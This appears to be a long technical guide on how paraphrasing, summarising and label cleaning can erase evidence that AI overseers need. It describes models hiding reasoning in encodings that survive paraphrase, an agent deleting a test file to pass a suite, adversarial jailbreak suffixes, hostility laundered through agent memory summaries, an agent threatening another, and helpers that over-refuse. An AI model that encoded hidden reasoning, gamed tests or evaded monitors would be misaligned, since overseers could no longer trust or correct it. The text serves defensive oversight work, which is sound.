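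Later, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained models to hide their reasoning in encoded form, then measured how much information could survive paraphrasing. Under the right conditions, their best schemes carried no more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, and a kilobyte is about 170 English words. That is very little in a short trace, but at that rate a 100-kilobyte trace could carry 300 bits, enough for a short sentence.

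Another version of the test uses training. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes an experiment in which a developer trained a reasoning model's base model (the version before reinforcement learning) on either the reasoning model's traces or paraphrases of them. Performance was similar either way. This method avoids interrupting a model with unfamiliar text while it works, but it tests the slightly different question of whether another model can learn to reason well without the original wording.

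### What an unchanged score shows

An unchanged score shows that the model didn't need the wording that the paraphraser changed, on the tasks tested. Even this is informative only if the model needed its trace. Let A₀ be the model's accuracy without a trace, A₁ its accuracy with the original trace and A_p its accuracy with the paraphrase. The share of the trace's benefit that survives is:

retained benefit = (A_p − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

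In Lanham and colleagues' experiments, reasoning raised accuracy on a set of algebra problems from 28% to 43%. If hidden wording had supplied the whole benefit, removing it would have lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, which is easy to notice. On a set of easy science questions, the model scored about 96% with or without reasoning, a difference of less than one point, so paraphrase could hardly have lowered the score whatever the wording contained. A builder should therefore run the test on problems that the model can't solve without its trace.

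A lower score is ambiguous as well. The paraphraser may have lost a fact that the model needed, or the model may work less well from text in an unfamiliar style. Before concluding that a trace contains a code, someone has to compare the original with the paraphrase and rule out these other causes.

The paraphraser also needs to reword each short stretch of reasoning before the model continues. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that a model could reason in an encoded form for a long stretch and then state its conclusion in plain language. Paraphrasing only at the end would destroy the encoded steps but preserve the conclusion, so performance wouldn't fall.

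A weak paraphraser may miss important content, but a strong one, such as a copy of the model under test, might cooperate with that model and pass the hidden content along.

Some developers might want to paraphrase a model's reasoning throughout training, as a defence instead of a test. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that this would push the model to write in a form the paraphraser can interpret, since anything lost in the rewording would lower its performance. But the model might also learn a code that survives paraphrasing, and earlier research found that two models could still pass hidden messages through a paraphraser after enough training against it. The roadmap suggests training with one paraphraser and using a very different one afterwards, in the hope that the code won't survive the second.

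Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that a paraphrase test can't detect hidden content designed to survive rewording.

A trace with no code in it may still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined steps that appeared to come after the model had settled on an answer. Cutting a trace off at one of these steps preserved or improved the final answer more often than cutting it at a comparable step elsewhere. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, models solving school mathematics problems often reached the right answer through invalid steps, especially on harder problems. Nobody was monitoring these models or penalising their traces. Paraphrasing such a trace would probably leave the score unchanged, because the model didn't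 rely on the steps.

### Why the monitor should still read the original

The paraphrase test measures whether the model can still do its task, not whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the paraphrase. Suppose a paraphraser changes "Removing the test will make the suite pass" to "Adjusting the tests should resolve the failure". The agent can delete the test file after either sentence, so its score stays the same, but a monitor that reads only the second may classify the deletion as routine maintenance.

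Odd wording can be evidence too. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a trace from OpenAI's o3 with word choices so strange that it's unclear whether they are a harmless habit or an attempt at a code. A paraphraser would replace them with ordinary English, so people reading the paraphrase wouldn't know there was anything to question.

For a test, the builder can paraphrase a copy of the reasoning and give the monitor the original. If the agent works from paraphrased reasoning in normal use, the monitor should read both versions side by side. The agent wrote the original but acted on the paraphrase, so a change between them may explain a mistake the agent would not otherwise have made.

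## Rewriting hostile prompts and red-team transcripts

Some attacks on language models depend on exact wording. For example, an attacker adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request, and a model that would normally refuse complies. Paraphrasing the prompt usually breaks the string, so a developer can have a helper model do this before the main model reads each prompt. However, the paraphrase can also remove evidence of the attempted attack.

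### Paraphrase as a defence

Jain and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this defence in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Their attack used a computer search to find a 20-token suffix, usually gibberish, that stops a model from refusing. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each harmful request together with its suffix, and the target model received only the paraphrase. For example, a request to outline a plan for hacking into a secure network became a request to "propose a strategy to breach a highly protected network", without the suffix, and the target refused it.

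| Target model | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, paraphrased | Same requests with no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing cancelled nearly all of the suffix's effect. It did little for Alpaca, which seldom refused harmful requests even without a suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came from the helper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a request, so Alpaca received the refusal instead.

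The defence also reduced performance on a standard set of harmless instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. The helper occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

Those models are long out of date, but a newer evaluation found a similar trade-off. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, using 50 harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Of the 450 attempts, 153 (34%) succeeded without a defence and three (0.67%) succeeded with paraphrasing. Only one defence stopped more attacks, and in a separate test it blocked every harmless prompt.

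However, paraphrasing also increased needless refusals. On 250 harmless prompts meant to reveal them, the share that Llama wholly or partly refused rose from 8% to 33%. The average rating of its answers fell from 76% to 47%, and the average response time rose from 14 to 41 seconds.

Paraphrasing also seems to have made plainly harmful requests, with no attack wording, more likely to succeed. On 200 such requests, Llama gave harmful help in 6.5% of cases with paraphrasing and 2.5% without. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 10.4% and 3.7%. The differences are only 8 to 14 requests, but the rate rose on both models. A plausible explanation is that the helper softened some requests enough for the main model to miss the harm.

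Some defences don't change the prompt. SafeProbing, which checks for signs of danger while the model writes its answer, held the nine attacks to a 5.1% success rate on Llama. The model refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts, slightly fewer than with no defence, and its answers scored 75%. A developer who also wants to study attacks may reasonably prefer this approach because it preserves the original prompt.

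### Evidence that the paraphrase removes

The strange wording that makes an attack work can also make it easy to detect. Jain and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It caught every prompt containing one of the standard suffixes but let through every plain harmful request. After paraphrasing, the hacking request reads as ordinary English, so this filter wouldn't flag it.

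A labeller who sees only the paraphrase will probably record a harmful question that the model refused. That record is accurate, but it omits that the user had an attack string and knew where to put it. If 300 accounts paste the same string in one week, the string may be the best evidence that they are connected, and the paraphraser deletes it from every prompt.

The detector should therefore read the raw prompt before the helper changes it. Jain and colleagues suggest having the helper paraphrase only the prompts the detector flags. Their detector flagged roughly one harmless prompt in ten, which is too many to block. But if paraphrasing makes the answers to those prompts 10% worse, average quality falls by only about 1%. The developer also keeps a flag attached to the original wording.

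Defences that work on the final answer can hide an attack too. Mia and colleagues tested an agent against an attack on its planning. Without a defence, 12% of the final answers were harmful, and a defence called Self-Eval reduced this to zero. Yet 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, which an overseer who read only the answers would have missed.

### A hostile reply behind a clean summary

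Agents that work together often share a running summary so that each doesn't have to read the full conversation. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested whether hostility could pass through such a summary without setting off a toxicity classifier. They simulated 200 pairs of discussion threads as follows:

1. Each pair began with the same real post from Reddit's politics forum. The researchers left out posts that were already toxic.
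2. The first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one thread and constructive in the other.
3. After each message, a helper model updated a summary of fewer than 80 words. Its prompt asked for the key points and the tone of the discussion.
4. Later agents read the summary and the message just before their own, then replied. Their instructions were the same in both threads and didn't encourage hostility.

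GPT-4o mini wrote both the replies and the summaries. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each text from 0 to 1, and the researchers used 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

Every summary passed, with an average score of 0.085 for the hostile threads and 0.0007 for the neutral ones. Wang and colleagues give this example of the kind of sentence that passes: "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". A monitor that used this classifier to scan only the summaries would have flagged none of the 200 hostile threads.

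The later replies were nevertheless different. They averaged 0.141 in the hostile threads and 0.001 in the neutral ones. Wang and colleagues call this *memory laundering*, and they measure it with the *sub-threshold propagation gap*, or SPG. Let M be the summary, v the next reply, tox the classifier's score and τ the threshold:

SPG(τ) = E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, hostile thread] − E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, neutral thread]

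E stands for the average. The formula includes only replies that followed a summary the classifier had passed. All the replies here did, so the gap is 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140.

The low average of 0.141 combines many civil replies with a few very hostile ones. In the hostile threads, one in twenty later replies scored about 0.93 or higher.

Wang and colleagues also report that at least 99% of the summaries would pass a much stricter threshold of 0.03, which doesn't fit their other figures. If 99% scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average could be at most about 0.035, well under the 0.085 they give for the hostile threads. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result at 0.5, but it means the 99% figure isn't good evidence that lowering the threshold would be useless.

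### Cleaning the messages or the summary

The researchers then tried removing the hostility at different points. *Gating* here means blocking a memory update when the classifier finds toxic text.

| Treatment | Average toxicity of summaries, hostile threads | SPG | Score exceeded by 5% of later replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.085 | 0.140 | 0.93 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.012 | 0.086 | 0.41 |
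| Gate memory updates | 0.014 | 0.103 | 0.68 |
| Replace toxic messages with a placeholder before summarising | 0.013 | 0.0004 | 0.26 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before summarising | 0.015 | 0.0006 | 0.28 |

Cleaning the messages first nearly eliminated the gap, while the methods applied to the memory left most of it. The summaries' scores hardly differed among the four treatments, so a builder checking only those scores couldn't tell which treatment had worked.

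Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should sanitise text before summarising it. The advice is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the order of the steps. Sanitising a message early also changed the copy that the next agent read alongside the summary. The memory treatments left that copy hostile, so the next agent may just have been responding to the insult in it.

The memory treatments were also weaker than their names suggest. The rewriting rule applied only to summaries scoring above 0.5. Without cleaning, no summaries scored that high, so the rule could have changed few, if any. As formally defined, the gate skipped the summary update whenever the new message was toxic. This kept the worst messages out of the memory before summarising, but the gap was still 0.103.

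In another condition, the agents read the summary without the previous message. The gap was 0.097, which suggests that the summary alone accounts for some of the influence. But toxicity averaged over all later replies rose by only 0.012. The two figures should be close when every summary passes the threshold, so the size of the summary's own effect is uncertain.

The effect also varied with the setting. In threads that branched into several conversations, the gap was 0.049. On Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008, which is weak evidence of any gap. Llama's results don't clearly favour early cleaning either. Rewriting the summaries reduced the gap to 0.003 and rewriting the messages to 0.005, a difference well within the margin of error.

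These results come from short, simulated political arguments scored by a single, fallible classifier. Wang and colleagues present them as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in real products. Overseers can be more confident that a toxicity classifier can let through a summary of a hostile conversation, because this only requires the summariser to describe an insult politely.

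### One copy for the agents, another for the overseer

Keeping separate copies, as with reasoning traces, lets a pipeline clean text before summarising it while still following the earlier advice to preserve flaws. Cleaning the only copy protects the agents but destroys the evidence. The pipeline should therefore store and label each raw message first, then summarise a cleaned copy into the agents' shared memory and keep the raw message's identifier beside the summary.

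Suppose one agent writes to another, "Approve my change or I'll wipe your branch," and the second agent approves it. A helper model then rewrites the message as "Please approve my change." An overseer who has only the cleaned copy sees a polite request and a routine approval, and misses the threat, which appears only in the raw record.

As with paraphrased reasoning, the overseer needs both the original and the cleaned copy. With only the original, the overseer would probably conclude that the second agent gave in to the threat, when that agent never saw the threat and approved the change for some other reason.

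The labels should stay in the overseer's files, because a shared-memory note that a colleague has been abusive could also influence later agents.

### Redacting a red-team archive

A company that wants to share its red-team transcripts with outside researchers, contractors or other teams has good reasons to remove personal data, slurs and dangerous instructions. But any of these may be the flaw that made the transcript worth keeping.

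Suppose a tester persuades an assistant to give a woman's home address, and a helper model replaces it with "[ADDRESS]". Readers can no longer tell whether the assistant revealed a real address, made one up or repeated one that the tester had typed. Revealing a real address is a serious privacy failure, inventing one is a factual error, and repeating the tester's text may be harmless. Someone has to record which of these happened before the helper model replaces the address.

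Redacting dangerous instructions can hide how dangerous they were. An assistant might give a working recipe for a poison, or one that leaves out an essential step, and after redaction both read "[instructions removed]". Before redaction, a qualified person should judge whether the recipe is correct, complete and specific enough to use. Otherwise a developer could count a confused answer and a dangerous one as equal failures, and might then release the more dangerous of two models.

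When a slur is replaced, the reader still needs to know whom the word targets, how severe it is, and whether the speaker is using it against someone or quoting it. Replacing it with "[slur against gay men, aimed at the other user]" preserves most of this information, whereas "[offensive word]" loses nearly all of it.

The helper should also keep the order and number of turns the same. If a tester asks for the same thing six times and the assistant gives in on the sixth, merging the requests into one makes the assistant look much easier to persuade than it was.

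### Softening without instructions

A general model may tone down a transcript even when the developer hasn't asked for redaction. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, gave GPT-4o mini 23,347 sentences containing slang, slurs or other sensitive expressions and asked it only to paraphrase them, three times each. One sentence opened by addressing someone with a homophobic slur. Two of the paraphrases changed the slur to "individual", and the third began "Hey there".

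Ten linguistics experts then sorted a sample of the originals and paraphrases into four classes (formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo) without knowing which texts were originals.

| Class of the original | Paraphrases in the same class |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

The more offensive the original sentence, the less likely its paraphrase was to stay in the same class. About half of the taboo sentences became merely informal. Only 232 of 70,041 attempts ended in outright refusal, so a builder who checked only for refusals would have missed nearly all of these changes.

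A second model may also fail to detect the softening. Ferrara and colleagues used six small open models to classify the same sentences, and the models' labels matched the experts' only 35–52% of the time. Several models tended to put the original and its paraphrase in the same class. These are older models, but a builder should still compare any automatic check with human judgements before relying on it.

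Other rewriting tasks can have similar effects. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages, all of which OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged. On average, the classifier still flagged 51% of the models' translations, 40% of their summaries and 32% of their polished versions. Chu and colleagues count a flagged output as a failure, because they think a model should stop when it meets harmful material. An overseer who uses one of these models as a helper should worry about the unflagged outputs instead, because the harm may have disappeared from them.

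These percentages only approximate survival rates, because the unflagged outputs include harmful text that the classifier missed, perhaps because the task had changed its language or length, as well as refusals and softened versions. The choice of task still clearly matters. The classifier flagged 96% of Qwen3's translations but only 42% of its polished versions, probably because a model asked to improve the writing changes more of it.

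Upgrading a helper model could preserve more hostility or less. Averaged over nine tasks, which also included writing stories and posts, the classifier flagged 36% of GPT-5.2's outputs and 22% of those from the older GPT-4 Turbo.

Better instructions can help. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method for translating Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, without losing its insults. GPT-4o mini worked best, so although it softened slurs by default, it can preserve more of them with a suitable prompt and human help. Hostility that depends on context or implication was still hard to keep.

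*LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) takes a safer approach by keeping the original text. When the researchers asked a model to clean and explain hateful memes, it often refused or filtered out the hateful parts. They changed the prompt so that the model listed the offensive expressions beside its explanation, then gave the detector both this list and the original text, which still contained anything the model had left out.

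### When the helper refuses

Refusals can also distort an archive, though they are easier to notice than softened sentences. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models were more likely to refuse inputs that were more toxic or that targeted people's nationality, religion or political ideology. Deleting the refused items would therefore make an archive look milder and hide attacks on some groups more than others.

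In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain severe abuse. The helper refuses to rewrite 30% of these and 2% of the others. If the pipeline drops every transcript the helper refuses, it loses only 48, but 30 of those contain severe abuse, so the share of such transcripts in the archive falls from 10% to 7.4%.

Whether dropping refusals matters depends on what the data is for. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines how models' edits change the opinions in people's texts, some of which contain hate speech. The researchers removed refusals so that they wouldn't count an apology as an edited opinion, which makes sense for that question. They asked Llama 3.1 70B twice whether each output was a refusal and removed it if either answer was "yes", which worked better than searching for keywords. An oversight pipeline can use the same check, but should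 send each refused item to someone who can read the original.

Refusals can also look like technical faults. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes asking models to repeat texts on social issues. DeepSeek often returned an error code with the message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an ordinary refusal. A pipeline that skips failed requests would silently drop these texts. In the first run with GPT-4.1, 103 of the 166 refusals were about the length of the text. A builder can fix those by splitting the text, so the log should include the reason for each refusal.

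Another helper model may solve the problem of refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, used translation to help English-language classifiers find toxic posts in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some posts. After further training on translation, it refused less often in every language, and it translated all the previously refused posts that human annotators checked. However, fewer refusals didn't always mean better evidence, because toxicity detection got worse for some languages with little training data.

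The most misleading mistake is to confuse the helper's refusal with the assistant's. Suppose a transcript shows an assistant explaining how to make a weapon, and the summariser returns, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." If the pipeline saves this as the summary, an overseer may think the assistant refused when it actually complied. Similarly, Alpaca's small improvement in the paraphrase test arose because the helper's refusals made the target model look safer than it was.

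The pipeline should save a helper's refusal in a separate field, never in place of the transcript or its summary. The labels below let an overseer interpret an altered transcript, as long as someone attaches them while the original text is still available.

| Change to the transcript | Labels to attach first |
|---|---|
| Redacting personal data | Type of data; whether the tester or the assistant supplied it; whether it was real; whether two mentions refer to the same person |
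| Replacing slurs | Target group; severity; who used the word; whether it was an attack or a quotation |
| Removing dangerous details | Whether the instructions were correct, complete and usable; who made that judgement; the turn at which the assistant complied |
| Paraphrasing or translating | Severity and target of any hostility; exact wording of any threat, kept in the restricted record |
| Any step the helper might refuse | Whether the original assistant complied; type and severity of the harm |

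## Cleaning preference labels and annotators' explanations

A preference label is usually a single letter or number, so a helper model can't reword it. But the model can polish the answers that the label compares, rewrite the annotator's explanation, or replace a label that looks wrong. People often call all three operations cleaning, but each damages the data differently and needs its own check.

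### A rude right answer and a polite wrong one

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to run a space heater from a power strip. Answer A reads, "No, obviously. It can overheat the strip and start a fire. Use the wall socket, genius." Answer B reads, "Great question! Yes, that's fine as long as the strip has an on/off switch."

Suppose raters give an answer 2 points for being right and 3 for being polite. Answer A is right but not polite, so it scores 2, while answer B is polite but wrong, so it scores 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 27% of comparisons. A helper model then rewrites A as "No. A heater can overheat a power strip, so please plug it into a wall socket." A now scores 5 and wins 88% of comparisons.

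Both results accurately record what raters think of the text they read, but a label may be wrong if the pipeline stores it with a version of the answers that the raters didn't see.

| Text the raters saw | Text stored with the label | How often A wins | What a reward model learns from such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 27% | Politeness counts for more than accuracy |
| Polished | Polished | 88% | Accuracy counts, with no evidence about rudeness |
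| Polished | Raw | 88% | Accuracy counts, and rudeness costs nothing |
| Raw | Polished | 27% | A wrong answer is better than a right one |

When labels for polished answers are attached to the raw text, A scores 2 points higher than B despite A's insult. Its greater accuracy would give it the same lead if both answers were polite, so the reward model learns to ignore rudeness, and training a chatbot on it does little to encourage civility.

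The reverse mismatch is worse here. Raters marked A down for an insult that the stored text no longer contains. The only remaining difference between the answers is that A is right, so the reward model learns to prefer dangerous advice. In a real dataset the effect would be weaker, because some wrong answers are rude too, and the labels on those pairs would favor the correct answer.

Storing polished text with labels for polished text avoids both mismatches. But the chatbot in training will produce unpolished answers, and a reward model that has never seen rudeness may score it unpredictably. The polishing model may also correct B's advice, leaving nothing to explain the label, as in the South African example. The safest approach is to collect labels on the raw answers and store an identifier for the exact version each rater saw. If someone polishes the answers later, the new versions need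 new labels.

The *JuICE* dataset (2026) tests whether models can spot cultural mistakes in other models' writing, such as a story set in Bangladesh that puts a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b corrected the grammar, spelling and punctuation of the 1,050 answers before annotators saw them, so that surface mistakes wouldn't dominate the results.

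That makes sense for a study of culture, but annotators still marked many language mistakes, which made up 59.9% of the errors that people found in the Bengali answers. Those labels apply to the proofread text, so they don't measure how well the original models write Bengali.

Tone can change preferences even when an answer's conclusion stays the same. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers took replies to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and rewrote them to sound more receptive. They also checked that the conclusions of the human-written replies hadn't changed. Participants preferred the receptive versions, even if they didn't sympathise with the asker. When the verdict went against the asker, this preference was about four times as strong for human replies as for models' replies, which were probably receptive already. A helper that polishes every answer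 can therefore favour answers that were rougher to begin with.

Polishing doesn't always help, though. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to favour model-improved scientific texts for clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

### Rewriting an annotator's explanation

An explanation can show how serious a flaw is, how sure the annotator is and whether the complaint is a matter of taste. For *JuICE*, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors, explained them and rated their importance as high, medium or low. Other annotators then checked the errors. The explanations were in several languages and varied in detail, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them in consistent English.

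The researchers manually reviewed 200 of the rewritten annotations. Two contained added details, and none introduced a factual error. Additions were far rarer than in the French consultation, although the tasks differ and Gemini is newer and larger than most of the models used there.

If the 200 explanations were a random sample, finding no inaccuracies among them puts the upper limit on the inaccuracy rate at about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, roughly 110 of the explanations for the final dataset's 7,470 errors would be inaccurate. Two of the 200 explanations added details, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

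These limits apply only to the faults the reviewers counted. The published result covers additions and inaccuracies but gives no figure for omissions. Suppose an Indonesian annotator writes, "Maybe it's just my family, but jasmine makes me think of funerals, so this gave me a shock." A model might rewrite this as "In Indonesia, the scent of jasmine is associated with funerals." A reviewer looking for false or extra facts could easily approve the new version, even though it omits the annotator's doubt and shock.

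The prompt makes such losses more likely by having the model write a polished explanation that focuses on the core reasoning and use the second annotator's comments to resolve disagreements. A reader of the result may never learn that there was a disagreement. Annotators rated importance separately, which helps preserve severity, but they did not rate confidence.

A reviewer should compare each rewritten explanation with the original and list anything lost, because asking people whether they like the new explanations won't reveal what is missing. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally with annotations by people and by AI but significantly preferred the AI's narrative style and formatting. The pipeline should also keep the explanation in its original language and have annotators rate their own confidence before any model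 rewrites their words.

### When the label really is wrong

The case for cleaning labels is strong, because widely used datasets contain many mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, examined four datasets that record whether a text agrees with its source. Four models, each with four prompts, relabelled 640 examples. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples without seeing the original labels or the models'.

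One dataset labeled "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported, although the source named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee that year. Across the four datasets, between 6% and 21% of the sampled labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

The confidence threshold matters because most disagreements were not label errors. The published percentages imply about 182 disagreements, of which 84 were label errors. Flipping every disputed label would have fixed those 84 errors but introduced 98 new ones.

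Correcting the test labels raised some models' measured performance by up to 15% and moved one older model from second place to eighth out of nine. But the experts didn't recheck labels that the models agreed with, so any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the dataset. For the same reason, the corrections could raise the combined models' score but never lower it.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every child has a mother". Two reviewers trained in logic checked every item in the study, 275 from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and also checked each other's work. They found wrong translations in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. In one, the English sentence meant that a vacation is relaxing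 if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula meant that every relaxing vacation includes both.

The FOLIO rate is high partly because some items are whole stories, which count as wrong if any sentence is wrong. If each faulty item has one bad sentence, the error rate per sentence is about 18%.

After the corrections, the FOLIO score of Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B rose by 11 points. The researchers also tidied the vocabulary that the models had to use, so a clearer task may explain some of the gain.

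The reviewers marked ambiguous sentences separately, and these made up 17.8% of FOLIO and 51% of MALLS. The reviewers also published each old formula beside the new one and explained the corrections, so a user who thinks "either monkeys or birds" allows for an animal that is both can choose a different reading.

Checking everything by hand is slow, so Brunello and colleagues also tested a way to prioritize what people review. A model judges each formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and proposes replacements for the wrong and uncertain ones. A person reviews unreadable outputs first, then uncertain cases, then formulas judged wrong, and finally those judged right. In a simulation with Gemma and a reviewer who made no mistakes, accuracy reached 90% after the reviewer checked about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. Reaching the same accuracy by reviewing the original data in random order required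 checking 76% of either dataset.

On a third dataset, which was already correct, the models' changes reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. Brunello and colleagues still advise testing the method on a small set with known answers before using it on new data, because the method depends on the model rarely rejecting a correct item.

### One thousand labels

Suppose a company has 1,000 labels, of which 850 are right. Fifty of the right labels record a rare flaw that the cleaning model can't detect, such as a veiled threat. The model corrects 120 of the 150 wrong labels but also flips those 50 right ones.

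| Labels | Right before cleaning | Right after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 920 (92%) |
| The 50 that record the rare flaw | 50 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| The other 950 | 800 (84%) | 920 (97%) |

Overall accuracy has improved, but anything trained on these labels will learn that veiled threats are harmless. If a wrong label on a threat does more than 2.4 times (120 divided by 50) as much harm as an ordinary wrong label, the cleaning has made the dataset worse. A test set cleaned by the same model would hide this, because a monitor would score higher for missing the threats.

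A builder can find the model's mistakes much faster by checking the changed labels than the finished dataset. The model changed 170 labels, 50 of them wrongly. A random 20 of the changed labels would include about six of these mistakes, enough for a reviewer to notice that they all concern threats. A random 20 from the whole dataset would include about one.

Real models also have serious blind spots, though less complete ones. When *JuICE* compared ten models with native speakers, the best model found only 48% of the errors that people had found. If one of these models cleaned the data by deleting every reported error it couldn't find itself, it would delete more than half of them.

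It would also delete some types much more than others. On the full set of errors, the six strongest models found 36–72% of explicit language mistakes, but only 19–31% of cases where an answer left out essential cultural context. Definitions and examples of each type of error helped Gemma 4 find somewhat more of the subtle ones. Examples of only the simple types made it worse at finding four of the five subtle cultural and linguistic types it was tested on, so a cleaning prompt full of easy examples may cause a model to miss more subtle errors.

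### Flipping preferences

Correcting a preference is harder than correcting a fact. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model. On every dataset, the average score was lower when GPT-4o flipped the labels it disagreed with than with no cleaning.

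The most successful method removed the pairs whose labels conflicted with the majority vote of six reward models. This raised the average score on all four datasets, while flipping the labels of the same pairs raised it on only one.

GPT-4o was more favourable about the data it had flipped, rating the resulting answers at least as good as those from uncleaned data in 51.5% to 62.5% of comparisons. But these figures include ties, and the answers may have rated well only because they matched the preferences GPT-4o had put into the labels.

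Flipping a label assumes that one answer is better and the annotator chose the other. Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs the reward models had rejected. Many had vague prompts that led to generic or invented answers, and some labels were already right. In other pairs, both answers encouraged harmful behaviour, so neither label would make the pair a good example. By contrast, a text usually either agrees with its source or doesn't, which may be why Nahum and colleagues found that flipping high-confidence errors worked better than removing them.

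Removal can also erase a rare flaw, as the next section explains. Yeh and Li had no verified labels for comparison, so they couldn't count how many good labels each method discarded.

### When disagreement is information

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences released by Anthropic, are noisy. Yeh and Li cite 20–30% for the same data. Such estimates depend on what counts as noise, and some of the labels counted as noisy may come from careful raters who disagree.

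*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two pairs of answers. In the first, a user wants to move something to 10 AM, and one answer moves it to 2 PM. Almost every rater will reject that answer. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and sensible people could prefer either.

Their method adjusts the training for each item instead of overwriting its label. It uses a small set of expert-checked labels to estimate two error rates for an item x: μ(x), the chance that a good answer receives a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad answer receives a good one. These relate what raters record to what is true:

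P(good label | x) = (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)) × P(good answer | x) + ν(x)

If both error rates are 0.3, an answer that is certainly good receives a good label only 70% of the time, and the training accounts for this. Pan and colleagues report better results than with other noise-correction methods. But the approach assumes that each item has one true preference. In their second example, they treat practical help as the true preference, so a rater who prefers sympathy counts as a source of noise.

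That assumption is hard to defend in some of the cases that matter most. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and the same instructions, but their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

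In interviews, the three psychiatrists each described a coherent approach that conflicted with the others, with one emphasising safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, an average of 3 represents neither view. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is. Still, a cleaner that removed disputed items from this dataset would remove a disproportionate share of the suicide cases.

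Recording only one winning answer can also hide agreement among raters. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable. Three people judged each question, and for 79% of the 107 questions, a majority accepted more than one answer. The paper gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed.

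The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of questions would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers reflected real points of view.

Some disagreement carries no information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on context, to answers that reflect no preference.

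*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) offers a way to distinguish some errors from real differences in judgement. If an annotator prefers A to B but grades A "normal" and B "good", the record contradicts itself and needs correcting. If two annotators both prefer A, but one grades B "normal" and the other "bad", both judgements are legitimate.

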